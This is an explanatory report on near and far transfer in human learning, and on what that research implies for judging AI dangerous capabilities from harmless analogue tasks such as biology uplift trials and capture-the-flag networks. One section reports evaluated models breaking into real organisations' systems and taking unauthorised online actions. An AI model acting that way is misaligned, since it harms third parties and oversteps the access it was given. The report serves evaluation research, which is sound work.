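# Near and far transfer in human learning, and what it says about testing AI on harmless analogue tasks

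## Harmless analogue tasks and what their scores are meant to show

Transfer of learning occurs when skill gained in one task or setting carries over to another. Psychologists have run experiments on it since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether one kind of learning improved another and mostly found no benefit. The concept is now also used in testing artificial intelligence. AI developers and government institutes want to know whether a new large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that answers questions and, given the tools, operates a computer, could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They usually give the model a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and use its score to judge whether it could help with the dangerous one.

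In this report, the *analogue task* is the harmless task used in the test, and the *target task* is the dangerous one the tester wants to know about. Many papers use the term "proxy task" for the analogue. In Thorndike's experiments, skill carried over poorly from one task to another. If the same is true of models, analogue tests may be unreliable, but his experiments don't directly show that they are, because psychologists and AI testers have mostly been asking different questions.

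### Why testers stay away from the real task

The most direct way to test whether a novice could make a dangerous virus with a model's help is to let one try, but a successful attempt would produce the virus and a person who knows how to make it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accept stand-in tasks for such ethical and security reasons, and *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to release, recommends them for the same reasons.

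The largest public example is a biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was safe and does not replicate by itself. Specialists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. Half the novices had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, so the difference between the two groups' results measured what the models added.

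Participants in the stand-in tasks did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They did the tasks separately, not as parts of one project, and the testers had simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against concluding that their participants could carry out a complete project alone.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used an even simpler stand-in, a routine procedure on bacteria. Its participants were employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. The reasoning was that people without training in biology more often lack skill than knowledge. Written questions about biology are also analogue tasks, and much cheaper, but Active Site compares answering them to memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how somebody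 drives.

In computer security, the usual analogue is the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a secret string, the flag, on a machine built for the purpose, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Grading is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds whole imitation networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one where an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours.

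Attacking a real company would do real damage, so a security analogue is harmless only while the model can't reach real systems. In 2026 testers caused some damage by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had counted four such incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate AISI test in which the testers gave the model internet access on purpose and it took unauthorised actions online.

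### From danger to score

The reasoning goes from a danger to a target task, then to an analogue task and its score, and finally back to a conclusion about the target task. The biology column below restates the trial just described. The security column follows an example in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

| | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
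| Danger | A novice makes a dangerous virus with a model's help | A model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a security apprentice, and that person attacks critical infrastructure |
| Target task | The laboratory work for that virus | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in the real systems |
| Analogue task | Comparable work on a harmless virus | Capture-the-flag challenges that call for the same two skills |
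| Score | Share of novices who succeed with the model, against the share who succeed without it | Performance on the challenges, against an apprentice's |
| Conclusion from a low score | The model would add little to a novice's chances with the dangerous virus | The model cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level |

The tester chooses or measures everything up to and including the score, but the conclusion is about a task that nobody has run. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it naive to argue, without further support, that if testers could not cause stand-in harm with a model, an outsider cannot cause actual harm with it. One reason they give is that a malicious outsider may put in much more effort than the testers did.

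Goemans and colleagues require that performance on the analogue correlate with the dangerous capability, either because the analogue resembles steps an attacker would have to take or because it predicts the capability for some other reason. The examples in *Safety Cases* rely on necessary steps. To test whether an AI system could survive on the internet and accumulate money, the paper suggests checking whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that cannot open an account presumably could not make much money online. This argument depends little on transfer, provided that the step really is necessary. Arguments from capture-the-flag scores and harmless viruses depend on it more, because they assume that ability at one task goes with ability at another.

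Developers use this reasoning to support an *inability argument*, the claim that a model is safe because it could not do the dangerous task even without safeguards. This argument is getting harder to make in biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that until recently companies could help rule out risks by showing that their models scored below experts on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. In July 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, and claimed inability only for novel ones. MCNAIR describes the same shift in a review of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, where the tests now assess whether a model could replace or speed up expert researchers. Low scores are still useful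 as evidence that a model cannot do harder tasks, such as original weapons research, but a harmless task that resembles such research is not easy to devise.

### Near and far transfer

Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, define *near transfer* as transfer between very similar contexts and *far transfer* as transfer between contexts that seem remote from one another. Take somebody who has learned to divide a restaurant bill according to what each person ate. Each diner's share is

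total bill × (price of that diner's dishes ÷ price of all the dishes).

Doing this at another restaurant, with other friends and other food, is near transfer. Dividing an apartment building's heating bill by floor area would be far transfer for most people, although the arithmetic is identical. The dishes, diners and apartments are *surface features*, the story, objects, wording or setting of a problem, which can change without changing its solution. The proportion is the *structure*, the relations that determine the solution. Surface features can also make different problems look alike. If the friends at the second restaurant have agreed to split the bill evenly, the situation looks the same but calls for different arithmetic.

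Perkins and Salomon call "near" and "far" intuitive notions with no strict measure of closeness, and they are unsure which word fits two puzzles that have the same logic but look entirely different. An analogue task and its target are often meant to be such a pair. The designer tries to keep the target's structure and change only what makes it dangerous.

It can be hard to tell whether this has worked. The biology trial used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. If the dangerous virus requires the same work, the choice of virus is a surface feature. But if it requires something that ordinary laboratory work never teaches, the designer has changed the structure of the task, and the test leaves out *hazard-specific knowledge*, which is knowledge that the target task requires and ordinary work in the same field does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly separates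 tests of general scientific knowledge and reasoning from tests of hazardous biological knowledge in its classification of biology tests.

### Does practice at A improve B, or does a score on A predict B?

*Training transfer* is the effect of practising task A on performance at task B. *Predictive carry-over* is how well a score on A predicts performance on B, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other, though the two are easily confused.

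Suppose that a class learns cookery from one textbook, with a chapter on sauces and a chapter on bread. Students differ in how much of the book they have absorbed. Write

sauce mark = *h* + *s*, and bread mark = *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the amount absorbed, and *s* and *b* stand for everything else that affects each mark, unrelated to *h* and to each other. If *s* and *b* have the same variance (the usual measure of spread), the correlation between the marks is

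Var(*h*) ÷ (Var(*h*) + Var(*s*)),

which comes to 0.5 when *h* varies as much as *s* does. An examiner who has seen only the sauce marks can therefore make a fair guess at the bread marks. Yet making sauces does nothing for anybody's bread. Give one student an extra week on sauces and *s* goes up, while the bread mark stays where it was. There is predictive carry-over and no training transfer.

For the reverse case, imagine a class that drills mental arithmetic until every pupil scores 20 out of 20. The drill also makes each pupil better at spotting mistakes on shop receipts, so the training does transfer. But the pupils still differ at checking receipts for other reasons, and since they all have the same drill score, it can't be used to identify who is better at it. Similarly, a benchmark on which every model gets full marks can't be used to identify which models are better at the task it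 stands in for.

An analogue test is useful only if scores on it predict performance on the real task. The best-known findings about people concern whether training in one task improves performance on another. In a 1923 study summarised by Perkins and Salomon, Thorndike compared pupils who had taken Latin with pupils who had not, and found that the Latin pupils did no better in their other subjects. A good mark in Latin might still have predicted a good mark in geometry reasonably well, since a diligent pupil may do well at both, but the study did not examine this.

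The cookery class somewhat resembles the way developers make language models. In *pre-training*, the long first stage, a developer adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. *Fine-tuning* is a much shorter, later stage of training on chosen examples, such as demonstrations of a task done well. In *reinforcement learning*, a person or a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

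Pre-training on more of the world's writing may make a model better at both harmless laboratory questions and dangerous ones, even if learning to answer one kind doesn't teach it to answer the other. This gives some reason to hope that analogue scores predict performance on the dangerous target task even if practice hardly transfers at all. The prediction should fail when someone has trained or held back one of the skills separately. If a developer fine-tunes a model heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, its score on them rises, but its ability against real systems may not. If hazardous material is removed from the training text, a good analogue score will overstate the model's ability at the target task. And an outsider who fine-tunes a mediocre model on the dangerous task alone could produce one that does better at that task than its analogue score suggests. In all of these cases, how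 much training transfers matters in practice again, because it determines how large the gap between the two skills becomes.

### Misses and false alarms

An analogue test can err in two ways. In a *miss*, the model fails the analogue task but can do the target task. In a *false alarm*, it passes the analogue but cannot do the target.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, on Cooling Tower, an imitation network AISI had built around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The model failed to complete the network because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI does not treat the failure as proof that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Whether this would count as a miss, meaning that the test failed to detect a real ability, depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. An attacker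 who must first get through the office computers would also be stuck, but one who already has a way past them might not be.

The same model took over the 32-step company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. But that network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The result is good evidence about small, weakly defended companies, and AISI claims no more than that. Treating it as proof that the model could break into a well-guarded bank would risk a false alarm.

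Many misses probably come from how the test is run rather than from the choice of analogue. Models sometimes do far better with careful prompts, with tools or after fine-tuning, and testers call the effort to get this best performance *elicitation*. *Safety Cases* therefore asks that the model fail at the analogue even after the developer has fine-tuned it for that task. Trials with human participants could also understate what a model will do for people later. METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use the model well, and that outsiders may spend months building tools that make it more useful.

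A false alarm leads a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily, which inconveniences its users and can delay useful science, whereas a miss may put a dangerous capability into general use. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want to put avoiding misses ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science. They want trials large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety.

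A low score is less reassuring when the dangerous capability is more common among the models being tested. Suppose a test gives high scores to 80 per cent of the models that can do the target task and to 30 per cent of those that cannot. If 10 models in 100 have the capability, 65 will score low, including 2 that have it, so a low-scoring model has about a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. If 50 in 100 have it, 45 will score low, including 10 that have it, and the chance rises to 22 per cent. A tester who worked out the reliability of a low score on the weaker models of a few years ago and applied that figure to this year's models would be far too confident.

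## Training experiments with people

Most evidence on training transfer in people comes from one kind of experiment. The experimenter tests people on task B, trains them on task A, and then tests them on B again. A control group takes both tests without the training. People often do better on a test the second time even if they weren't trained, and without a control group the experimenter would credit that improvement to the training.

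Suppose the trained group's average on B goes from 50 points to 58, and the control group's from 50 to 55. The training then accounts for three of the eight points. Three points may be a lot on one test and very little on another, so researchers who want to compare experiments convert the difference into an *effect size*:

(gain of the trained group − gain of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores before training.

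The standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If it is 10 points here, the effect size is 0.3. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.3 would be 4.5 points.

### Formal discipline and the paper rectangles

Around 1900, many educators believed in *formal discipline*, the doctrine that studying difficult subjects such as Latin strengthens the mind as a whole, somewhat as exercise strengthens a muscle. Bransford and Schwartz note in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999) that the idea has been discussed since the Greeks. If the doctrine were true, a pupil who learned to attend closely to Latin word endings would also attend more closely to other things.

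In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth looked for this general benefit between very similar tasks, where it should have been easy to find. They thought that everyday observation and some earlier experiments had already ruled it out for remote tasks. They asked each participant to estimate the areas, in square centimetres, of about 125 pieces of paper in various shapes. Participants could look at a card showing three squares of known area, but could not lay the paper over them. Participants then practised on paper rectangles of nearly identical proportions, with areas between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and looked up the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they took the original test again, without feedback.

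The table gives each person's average error after the practice divided by the average error before it. A figure of 0.70 means the error fell by 30 per cent, and a figure above 1 means the person got worse.

| Participant | Rectangles of the practised shape | Triangles, circles and other shapes in the same range of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Be. | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Br. | 0.61 | 0.83 |
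| J. W. | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| W. | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| E. B. | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Everyone except Be. improved less, or got worse by more, on the other shapes than on the rectangles. Two people's errors on the other shapes grew. Even with the rectangles, some of the skill depended on the conditions of practice. By the end of practice, E. B.'s guesses were off by 0.4 square centimetres on average. On the retest, which used rectangles of the same shape and sizes but gave no feedback, they were off by 4.1.

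Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and that practice at one task probably helps with another only where the two share *identical elements*. In one of their examples, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge that a triangle is about the same size. In another, someone who learns from feedback that their guesses run low can add a little to every later guess, whatever the shape. The subject Be. had picked up this habit, which they thought explained the unusually large improvement on the other shapes.

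Four of the six people got better at judging the other shapes, so the experiment does not rule out transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth claimed that improvement in one ability rarely brings *equal* improvement in another, and that the benefit shrinks quickly as the tasks become less alike. Some people judged one area much more accurately than areas just one square centimetre larger or smaller, and this happened more often than chance would explain.

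By modern standards the evidence is thin. This experiment had six participants and no control group, so nobody can tell whether J. W. lost some skill or just had a bad day. In a companion article by Thorndike and Woodworth, participants practised searching printed pages for one kind of word, such as those containing both *e* and *s*, and then searched for other kinds. As a rough control, eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. On the second attempt they needed 86 to 95 per cent of their original time, but they also overlooked more words.

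One of the trained participants, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. By the end, W.'s time had fallen by 30 per cent and the errors had halved. On other parts of speech, W. became only about 3 per cent faster, and errors rose from 15 to 50. The untrained people had saved more time than that just by repeating a test, so W.'s small saving is no evidence of transfer. Among five people who had practised on *e* and *s*, accuracy rose most on the new pairs that included one of those two letters, as the identical-elements theory predicts. Thorndike and Woodworth described the experiments as rough and able to show only general tendencies.

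### Judd's underwater targets

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, reported a more hopeful result in 1908. He had boys throw darts at an underwater target. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target appears slightly out of place, by an amount that depends on its depth. Judd explained refraction to one group and let the other learn from practice alone. The groups did about equally well at the first depth, but when he changed the depth, the boys who knew about refraction adjusted much more readily.

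Someone who tested the boys only at the first depth would have rated the groups equal and wrongly predicted how they would do at the second. An analogue test has the same weakness whenever people can succeed at it in two ways, only one of which works on the target task.

Later studies have supported Judd's general point. Bransford and Schwartz cite the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who found that students taught the concept behind the area of a parallelogram handled new problems better than students taught it as a computation. They also cite experiments on word processing, in which people who had learned how one program was organised went on to learn new programs faster. In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) list several controlled experiments, including Judd's, suggesting that people who understand a procedure adapt it to new settings better than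 people who learned it by rote. These reviewers are sympathetic to transfer and have picked studies that support their case. However, the studies cover darts, geometry and software, so the finding probably does not depend on the details of Judd's set-up.

Defenders of the identical-elements theory can reconcile it with Judd's result by counting the principle of refraction as an element shared by the tasks at both depths. This makes the theory hard to test, because if anything two tasks have in common can count as an element, one can always be found after transfer has occurred. Singley and Anderson later tried to remove this looseness by writing skills out as lists of rules.

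### Memory practice and brain training

K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) described an extreme case of a skill that did not transfer. A student practised repeating back strings of random digits for well over a year, until he could recall strings many times longer than most people can. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. When the experimenters tested him on letters, which he could not group this way, he did no better than anybody else.

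*Cognitive training*, or brain training, is based on the hope that exercises can strengthen a capacity more general than skill at the exercises themselves. Researchers have most often tried to train *working memory*, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time and manipulate it. In a "2-back" exercise, for example, a person watches a series of items and reports whenever one matches the item two steps earlier. Practice at this produces near transfer if it improves the person's score on a 3-back exercise, and far transfer if it improves their score on an intelligence test.

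Owen and colleagues (2010) had thousands of volunteers do brain-training exercises online for several weeks, while a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The volunteers got better at the exercises but showed no general improvement on tests they had not practised, even tests that called for similar abilities.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis of such experiments. It averages the results of several meta-analyses, each of which averages the results of individual experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The data came from 332 samples with 21,968 participants. Besides working-memory training, the programmes included video games, music and chess lessons, and "exergames", which combine cognitive games with physical exercise.

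Sala and colleagues corrected for two things that can make training look more effective than it is. The first is a placebo effect, in which people who believe they have been training their brains may try harder on the second test. A *passive* control group does nothing special between the tests and so has no such belief, while an *active* control group does some other demanding activity and may also expect to benefit. The second is *publication bias*, which makes the published average too high because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that found a benefit. Small experiments produce the most extreme results by chance, so if the published small ones lean towards large benefits, a statistician can estimate how many experiments with weaker results are missing.

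In the table, near transfer is the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks. Far transfer is the effect of any of the programmes on more remote abilities, such as reasoning, language and mathematics.

| Results included in the average | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments, uncorrected | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All experiments, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
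| Only experiments with active control groups, uncorrected | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Only experiments with active control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Near transfer shrank but remained after both corrections, while far transfer disappeared. Near transfer was larger in children than in adults. Differences in far transfer between programmes and between age groups were no larger than chance would produce, so there is little sign that, for example, music training produces far transfer and chess training does not.

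Some of the choices behind these figures favour a result of zero. Where the methods for detecting publication bias gave no evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally used the corrected estimate closest to zero. This has limited effect on the result for experiments with active control groups, because the uncorrected figure is only 0.04. Some categories also contain very few experiments. For example, only three of the chess experiments had an active control group.

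Most of the original experiments were too small to settle the question on their own. The typical group had about 20 people, but Sala and colleagues calculate that each group would need about 175 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3. Such small groups explain how the field could produce many exciting results that other laboratories then failed to repeat.

Researchers still disagree about control groups. *Cognitive training*, a later article by Gobet and Sala defending these conclusions, estimates that placebo effects add at most 0.15 to 0.20 to the apparent far transfer from working-memory training. Au and colleagues (2020) had found no meaningful difference between experiments with active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some experiments more than once and mixed near transfer with far. They also object that reviewers often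 accept almost any activity as an active control. One laboratory that reported unusually large benefits had often asked its control group to fill in biographical questionnaires, a task few people would expect to improve their thinking. When other researchers used the same training programme but gave the control group a demanding visual search task, they found a little near transfer and no far transfer.

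Meta-analyses from 2026 broadly agree with earlier ones. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies of healthy people that examined transfer between two kinds of memory task. In *span* tasks, people recall a list after a short delay. In *updating* tasks, such as the 2-back exercise, they keep replacing what they hold in mind. The average effect of training on one kind and testing on the other was 0.15. Training on updating improved span by 0.18, but training on span improved updating by only 0.05. The difference between the two directions falls just short of statistical significance overall, but the evidence for it is strong among children and adolescents.

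If this asymmetry is real, similarity alone cannot determine how far practice carries over between two tasks, because they are equally similar in both directions. Fu and colleagues suggest that practice at the more demanding task includes most of what the easier one requires.

Fu and colleagues also report that updating training improved abilities other than memory by 0.12. This could be a placebo effect rather than far transfer, because they accepted studies with passive control groups, and Sala and colleagues obtained the same figure before their corrections.

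In *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked at people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia. They found only eight suitable trials. Soon after training, the estimated far transfer was 0.23, but plausible values ranged from −0.35 to 0.81, and the estimate fell to 0.00 when they left out a single trial. Twelve weeks or more after training ended, both near and far transfer were close to zero.

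Positive results still appear. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* describes a trial with 89 children, some of whom did six sessions of memory exercises. Those children improved at exact calculation but not at estimating. The researchers think this is because exact calculation overlaps with the trained skills, which would fit the identical-elements theory. But each group had only about 30 children, and earlier trials of that size have produced promising results that did not hold up.

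### Statistics lessons and years at school

Brain training may be an unfair test of whether people can learn anything general, since a 2-back exercise teaches nothing people would want to apply elsewhere. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) taught something with many uses, the law of large numbers. According to this law, a large random sample gives a more reliable picture of the whole than a small one. For example, a restaurant that was superb on one visit will probably be less good on the next, because one visit is a small sample and an unusually good meal is partly luck. Even brief instruction made people more likely to reason this way about everyday problems, including ones unlike the examples in the lesson.

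This resembles Judd's result. In both cases the experimenters taught a principle and then set a new task to which it applied. Neither experiment suggests that the lesson would help with tasks unrelated to refraction or samples, so they do not support the theory of formal discipline. But they do show that training can help with a task that looks very different, provided that the learner has understood the rule and recognises where it applies.

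Schooling is the other important positive case. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of how education affects intelligence-test scores and found that additional schooling raises them. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to miss school, so many of these studies use differences in schooling that policies happen to create. For example, researchers can compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but have had different amounts of teaching.

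Sala and colleagues accept that the effect of schooling is fairly consistent but call it modest. They argue that if years of demanding schoolwork produce only a small effect, a few weeks of brain training can hardly produce a larger one. That is a good argument against brain-training companies. But even a small, consistent effect is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that the lack of generalisation is "an invariant of human cognition". The conflict is smaller if much of the effect of schooling is nearer transfer than it appears, since many intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach.

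### Detterman's case and the reply to it

In the book *Transfer on Trial* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman wrote that most studies fail to find transfer, and that those claiming to find it do so only by very generous criteria. He saw nothing in the literature to contradict Thorndike's view that transfer is rare and that its likelihood depends on how similar the two situations are. He therefore advised teachers, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (quoted in the Econlib blog post *The Return of the Voice of Cold, Hard Truth*).

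Whether an experiment shows transfer depends partly on how transfer is defined. Detterman defined it as the extent to which people repeat a learned behaviour in a new situation. Schwartz and colleagues object that this excludes people who sensibly change what they learned. They cite educated adults who compared prices in a shop without using the calculation methods they had learned at school. The anthropologist Jean Lave took this as a failure of transfer, but Schwartz and colleagues suggest that school mathematics may have helped the shoppers invent quicker methods of their own. They cite as evidence a study of Brazilian bookmakers, who all handled routine bets in much the same way, though those with more schooling coped better with unfamiliar problems. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and the better-schooled bookmakers may have differed from the others in many other ways.

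Bransford and Schwartz had made a broader objection in 1999. In the usual experiment, people face the new problem alone, without books or a chance to try something and correct it. Bransford and Schwartz call this *sequestered problem solving*, after juries that a court isolates from outside influence. They argue that outside the laboratory, education matters mainly because it helps people learn the next thing faster. They call this *preparation for future learning* and think experimenters should measure it directly.

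Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that they had based their findings on ability in a single test, "not on the ability to improve". Practice on one task, they pointed out, might not make people better at a second task but might still help them learn it faster.

An experiment that Schwartz and Bransford published in 1998 shows how much the choice of test can matter. They wanted students to learn about theories of memory, and divided them into three groups:

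- One group studied simplified data from classic memory experiments, looking for patterns, and then heard a lecture.
- Another group wrote a summary of a textbook chapter about the same experiments, and then heard the same lecture.
- The last group studied the data twice and heard no lecture.

All the students then predicted the results of a new experiment. Those who had studied the data and heard the lecture did much better than those who had summarised the chapter and heard the same lecture. Those who had studied the data without a lecture did very poorly. Studying the data had prepared students to understand the lecture, but the researchers would have concluded that it was a waste of time if they had tested only the group that heard no lecture.

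Bransford and Schwartz also describe a study of people learning text-editing programs. Knowing one program helped people learn another, but much more on the second day than on the first. A single test at the start would have missed most of the benefit.

Their best-known example is weaker. Fifth-graders and college students had to devise a plan to save the bald eagle in their state, and both groups' plans were very poor. The researchers then asked the students what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and what had threatened the eagles. Bransford and Schwartz credit the better questions to the college students' earlier education. But college students are also older and a more select group, and the study had no control group to separate the effects of education, age and selection. Nobody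 measured whether the better questions led to a better plan. Schwartz and colleagues report that in a later version with school principals, the principals began to look things up online and were making progress when the workshop ended. This is encouraging, but it is also not a measurement of whether better questions lead to better plans.

The reply therefore rebuts the claim that a failed one-off test proves that earlier learning was useless. It is weaker evidence that far transfer is common, because the training, lecture and final test in the lecture experiment were all about memory experiments, and text editors are much alike.

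The objection also applies to analogue tests. A test is sequestered if it gives a person or a model one attempt at an unfamiliar task, without reference works or feedback. A real attacker would not work under those conditions. The novices in Active Site's biology trial could look things up throughout, which is closer to what Bransford and Schwartz recommend.

### Cause and prediction

A training experiment can identify a cause. If the experimenter assigns people at random to large groups, the groups should be alike on average before the training begins. If the trained group then gains more on task B, the training is the likely reason. But if the control group is passive, the experimenter can't tell whether the gain came from the exercises themselves or just from the participants' belief in them. A good active control group lets the experimenter rule out the belief.

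Training experiments measure whether training one ability improves another, not whether a person's score on one predicts their performance on the other. Sala and colleagues note that working-memory capacity correlates highly with reasoning ability and is an important predictor of school and work performance, even though training it does not measurably improve reasoning. Their far-transfer estimate of zero therefore doesn't show that memory tests are useless for predicting other things.

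Some researchers found that the people who improved most at a memory exercise also improved most on an intelligence test, and took this as a sign that the training had worked for those people. Thorndike and Woodworth had already warned that two abilities can be correlated without practice at one having improved the other. Gobet and Sala point out that this pattern can appear even when training has no effect. For example, somebody who slept badly before the first session and well before the last will probably improve on both the exercise and the test. Researchers need a control group to tell whether the training caused the improvement.

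When practice at one task does not transfer, it can also make a pass mark misleading. Suppose three people score 4, 6 and 8 on a memory puzzle, and 40, 60 and 80 on a reasoning test. A month of practice raises each puzzle score by three points but leaves the reasoning scores unchanged. Before the practice, a puzzle score of 7 would have suggested a reasoning score of about 70. After it, the person who scores 7 on the puzzle scores 40 on reasoning. The puzzle still ranks the three people correctly, but anyone who compares them with untrained people, or applies a pass mark based on untrained people, will overestimate how well they reason.

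## Training experiments with language models

When researchers run the same experiment on a language model, they can use a copy saved before the training as the control. This is a better control than any group of people, because the copy differs from the trained model only in the training. There is no placebo effect, and taking the test once doesn't improve later scores, because a model retains nothing from a test unless somebody trains it on the questions.

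Chance still affects the results. A model's output is partly random, so its score varies from one run of the test to the next, and two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Asking each question many times reduces the first kind of variation, but repeating the training is much more expensive, so researchers often train only one model per condition.

### Reinforcement learning on one subject, tests on others

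In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gains from reinforcement learning extend to subjects that the training did not cover. They compared 18 *open-weight* models, whose internal numbers (parameters) anyone can download, with the versions from before their reinforcement learning. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and their makers had disclosed what the training data covered. Hu and colleagues tested them on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

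For each domain they calculated

gain = Σ *n* × (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ Σ *n*,

where *n* is the number of answers collected on each benchmark, so that long benchmarks count for more than short ones. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

Results varied widely between models. Only 10 of the 18 improved in the domains they were trained on, and without two models from a single family, the average change there would be a loss. In unseen domains, six models improved, one by 24 points. Three others lost more than 23 points each, and without them the average change in unseen domains would be a gain of 1.3 points. The medians, which extreme cases barely affect, are a gain of 1.7 points in trained domains and a loss of 2.5 in unseen ones. The overall direction of the averages is therefore probably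 right, but they are a poor guide to how any particular model will change.

Some of the scores may not reflect reasoning. After training on financial questions, one model's score fell from 3.3 to 1.3 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about a third correct. Scores this far below chance suggest that the grading program usually failed to find an answer in the expected form, both before and after training.

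Many of the 18 models had trained on a mixture of subjects, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Outside its own domain, no copy improved by a statistically significant amount, and the copies trained on mathematics and programming got significantly worse. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. Training with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm gave almost the same result.

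When Hu and colleagues started from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on mathematics raised its scores in untrained domains by 1.4 points, a statistically significant increase. They stress that the gap between trained and unseen domains was still about five points, as it was in the other runs. But it matters to a safety tester whether ability at the untrained task went up or down, and in this run it went up slightly.

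Similarity between subjects affected transfer. Training in mathematics helped with programming, but training in neither subject helped with law or medicine. Hu and colleagues think this is because mathematics and programming both proceed by strict logical steps. Their explanation is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements.

Hu and colleagues also found an asymmetry, as Fu and colleagues did with memory exercises. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got better at mathematics, but mathematics training did not help with knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that loose, open-ended reasoning includes strict reasoning as a component. However, the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got worse at those questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned the broader skill.

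### Learning from demonstrations and from rewards

Hu and colleagues attribute the limited transfer to reinforcement learning itself. But their experiments compare models trained with reinforcement learning to models given no further training. They don't test the usual alternative, *supervised fine-tuning* on demonstrations, which might produce even less transfer.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning under the old rule raised a model's accuracy under the new rule from 11.5 to 15 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4 per cent. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to treat face cards as tens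 regardless of the instructions. A navigation task with changed directions gave the same pattern. Chu and colleagues still found supervised fine-tuning useful as a first stage, because it taught the model to give answers in a form that the reward program could grade.

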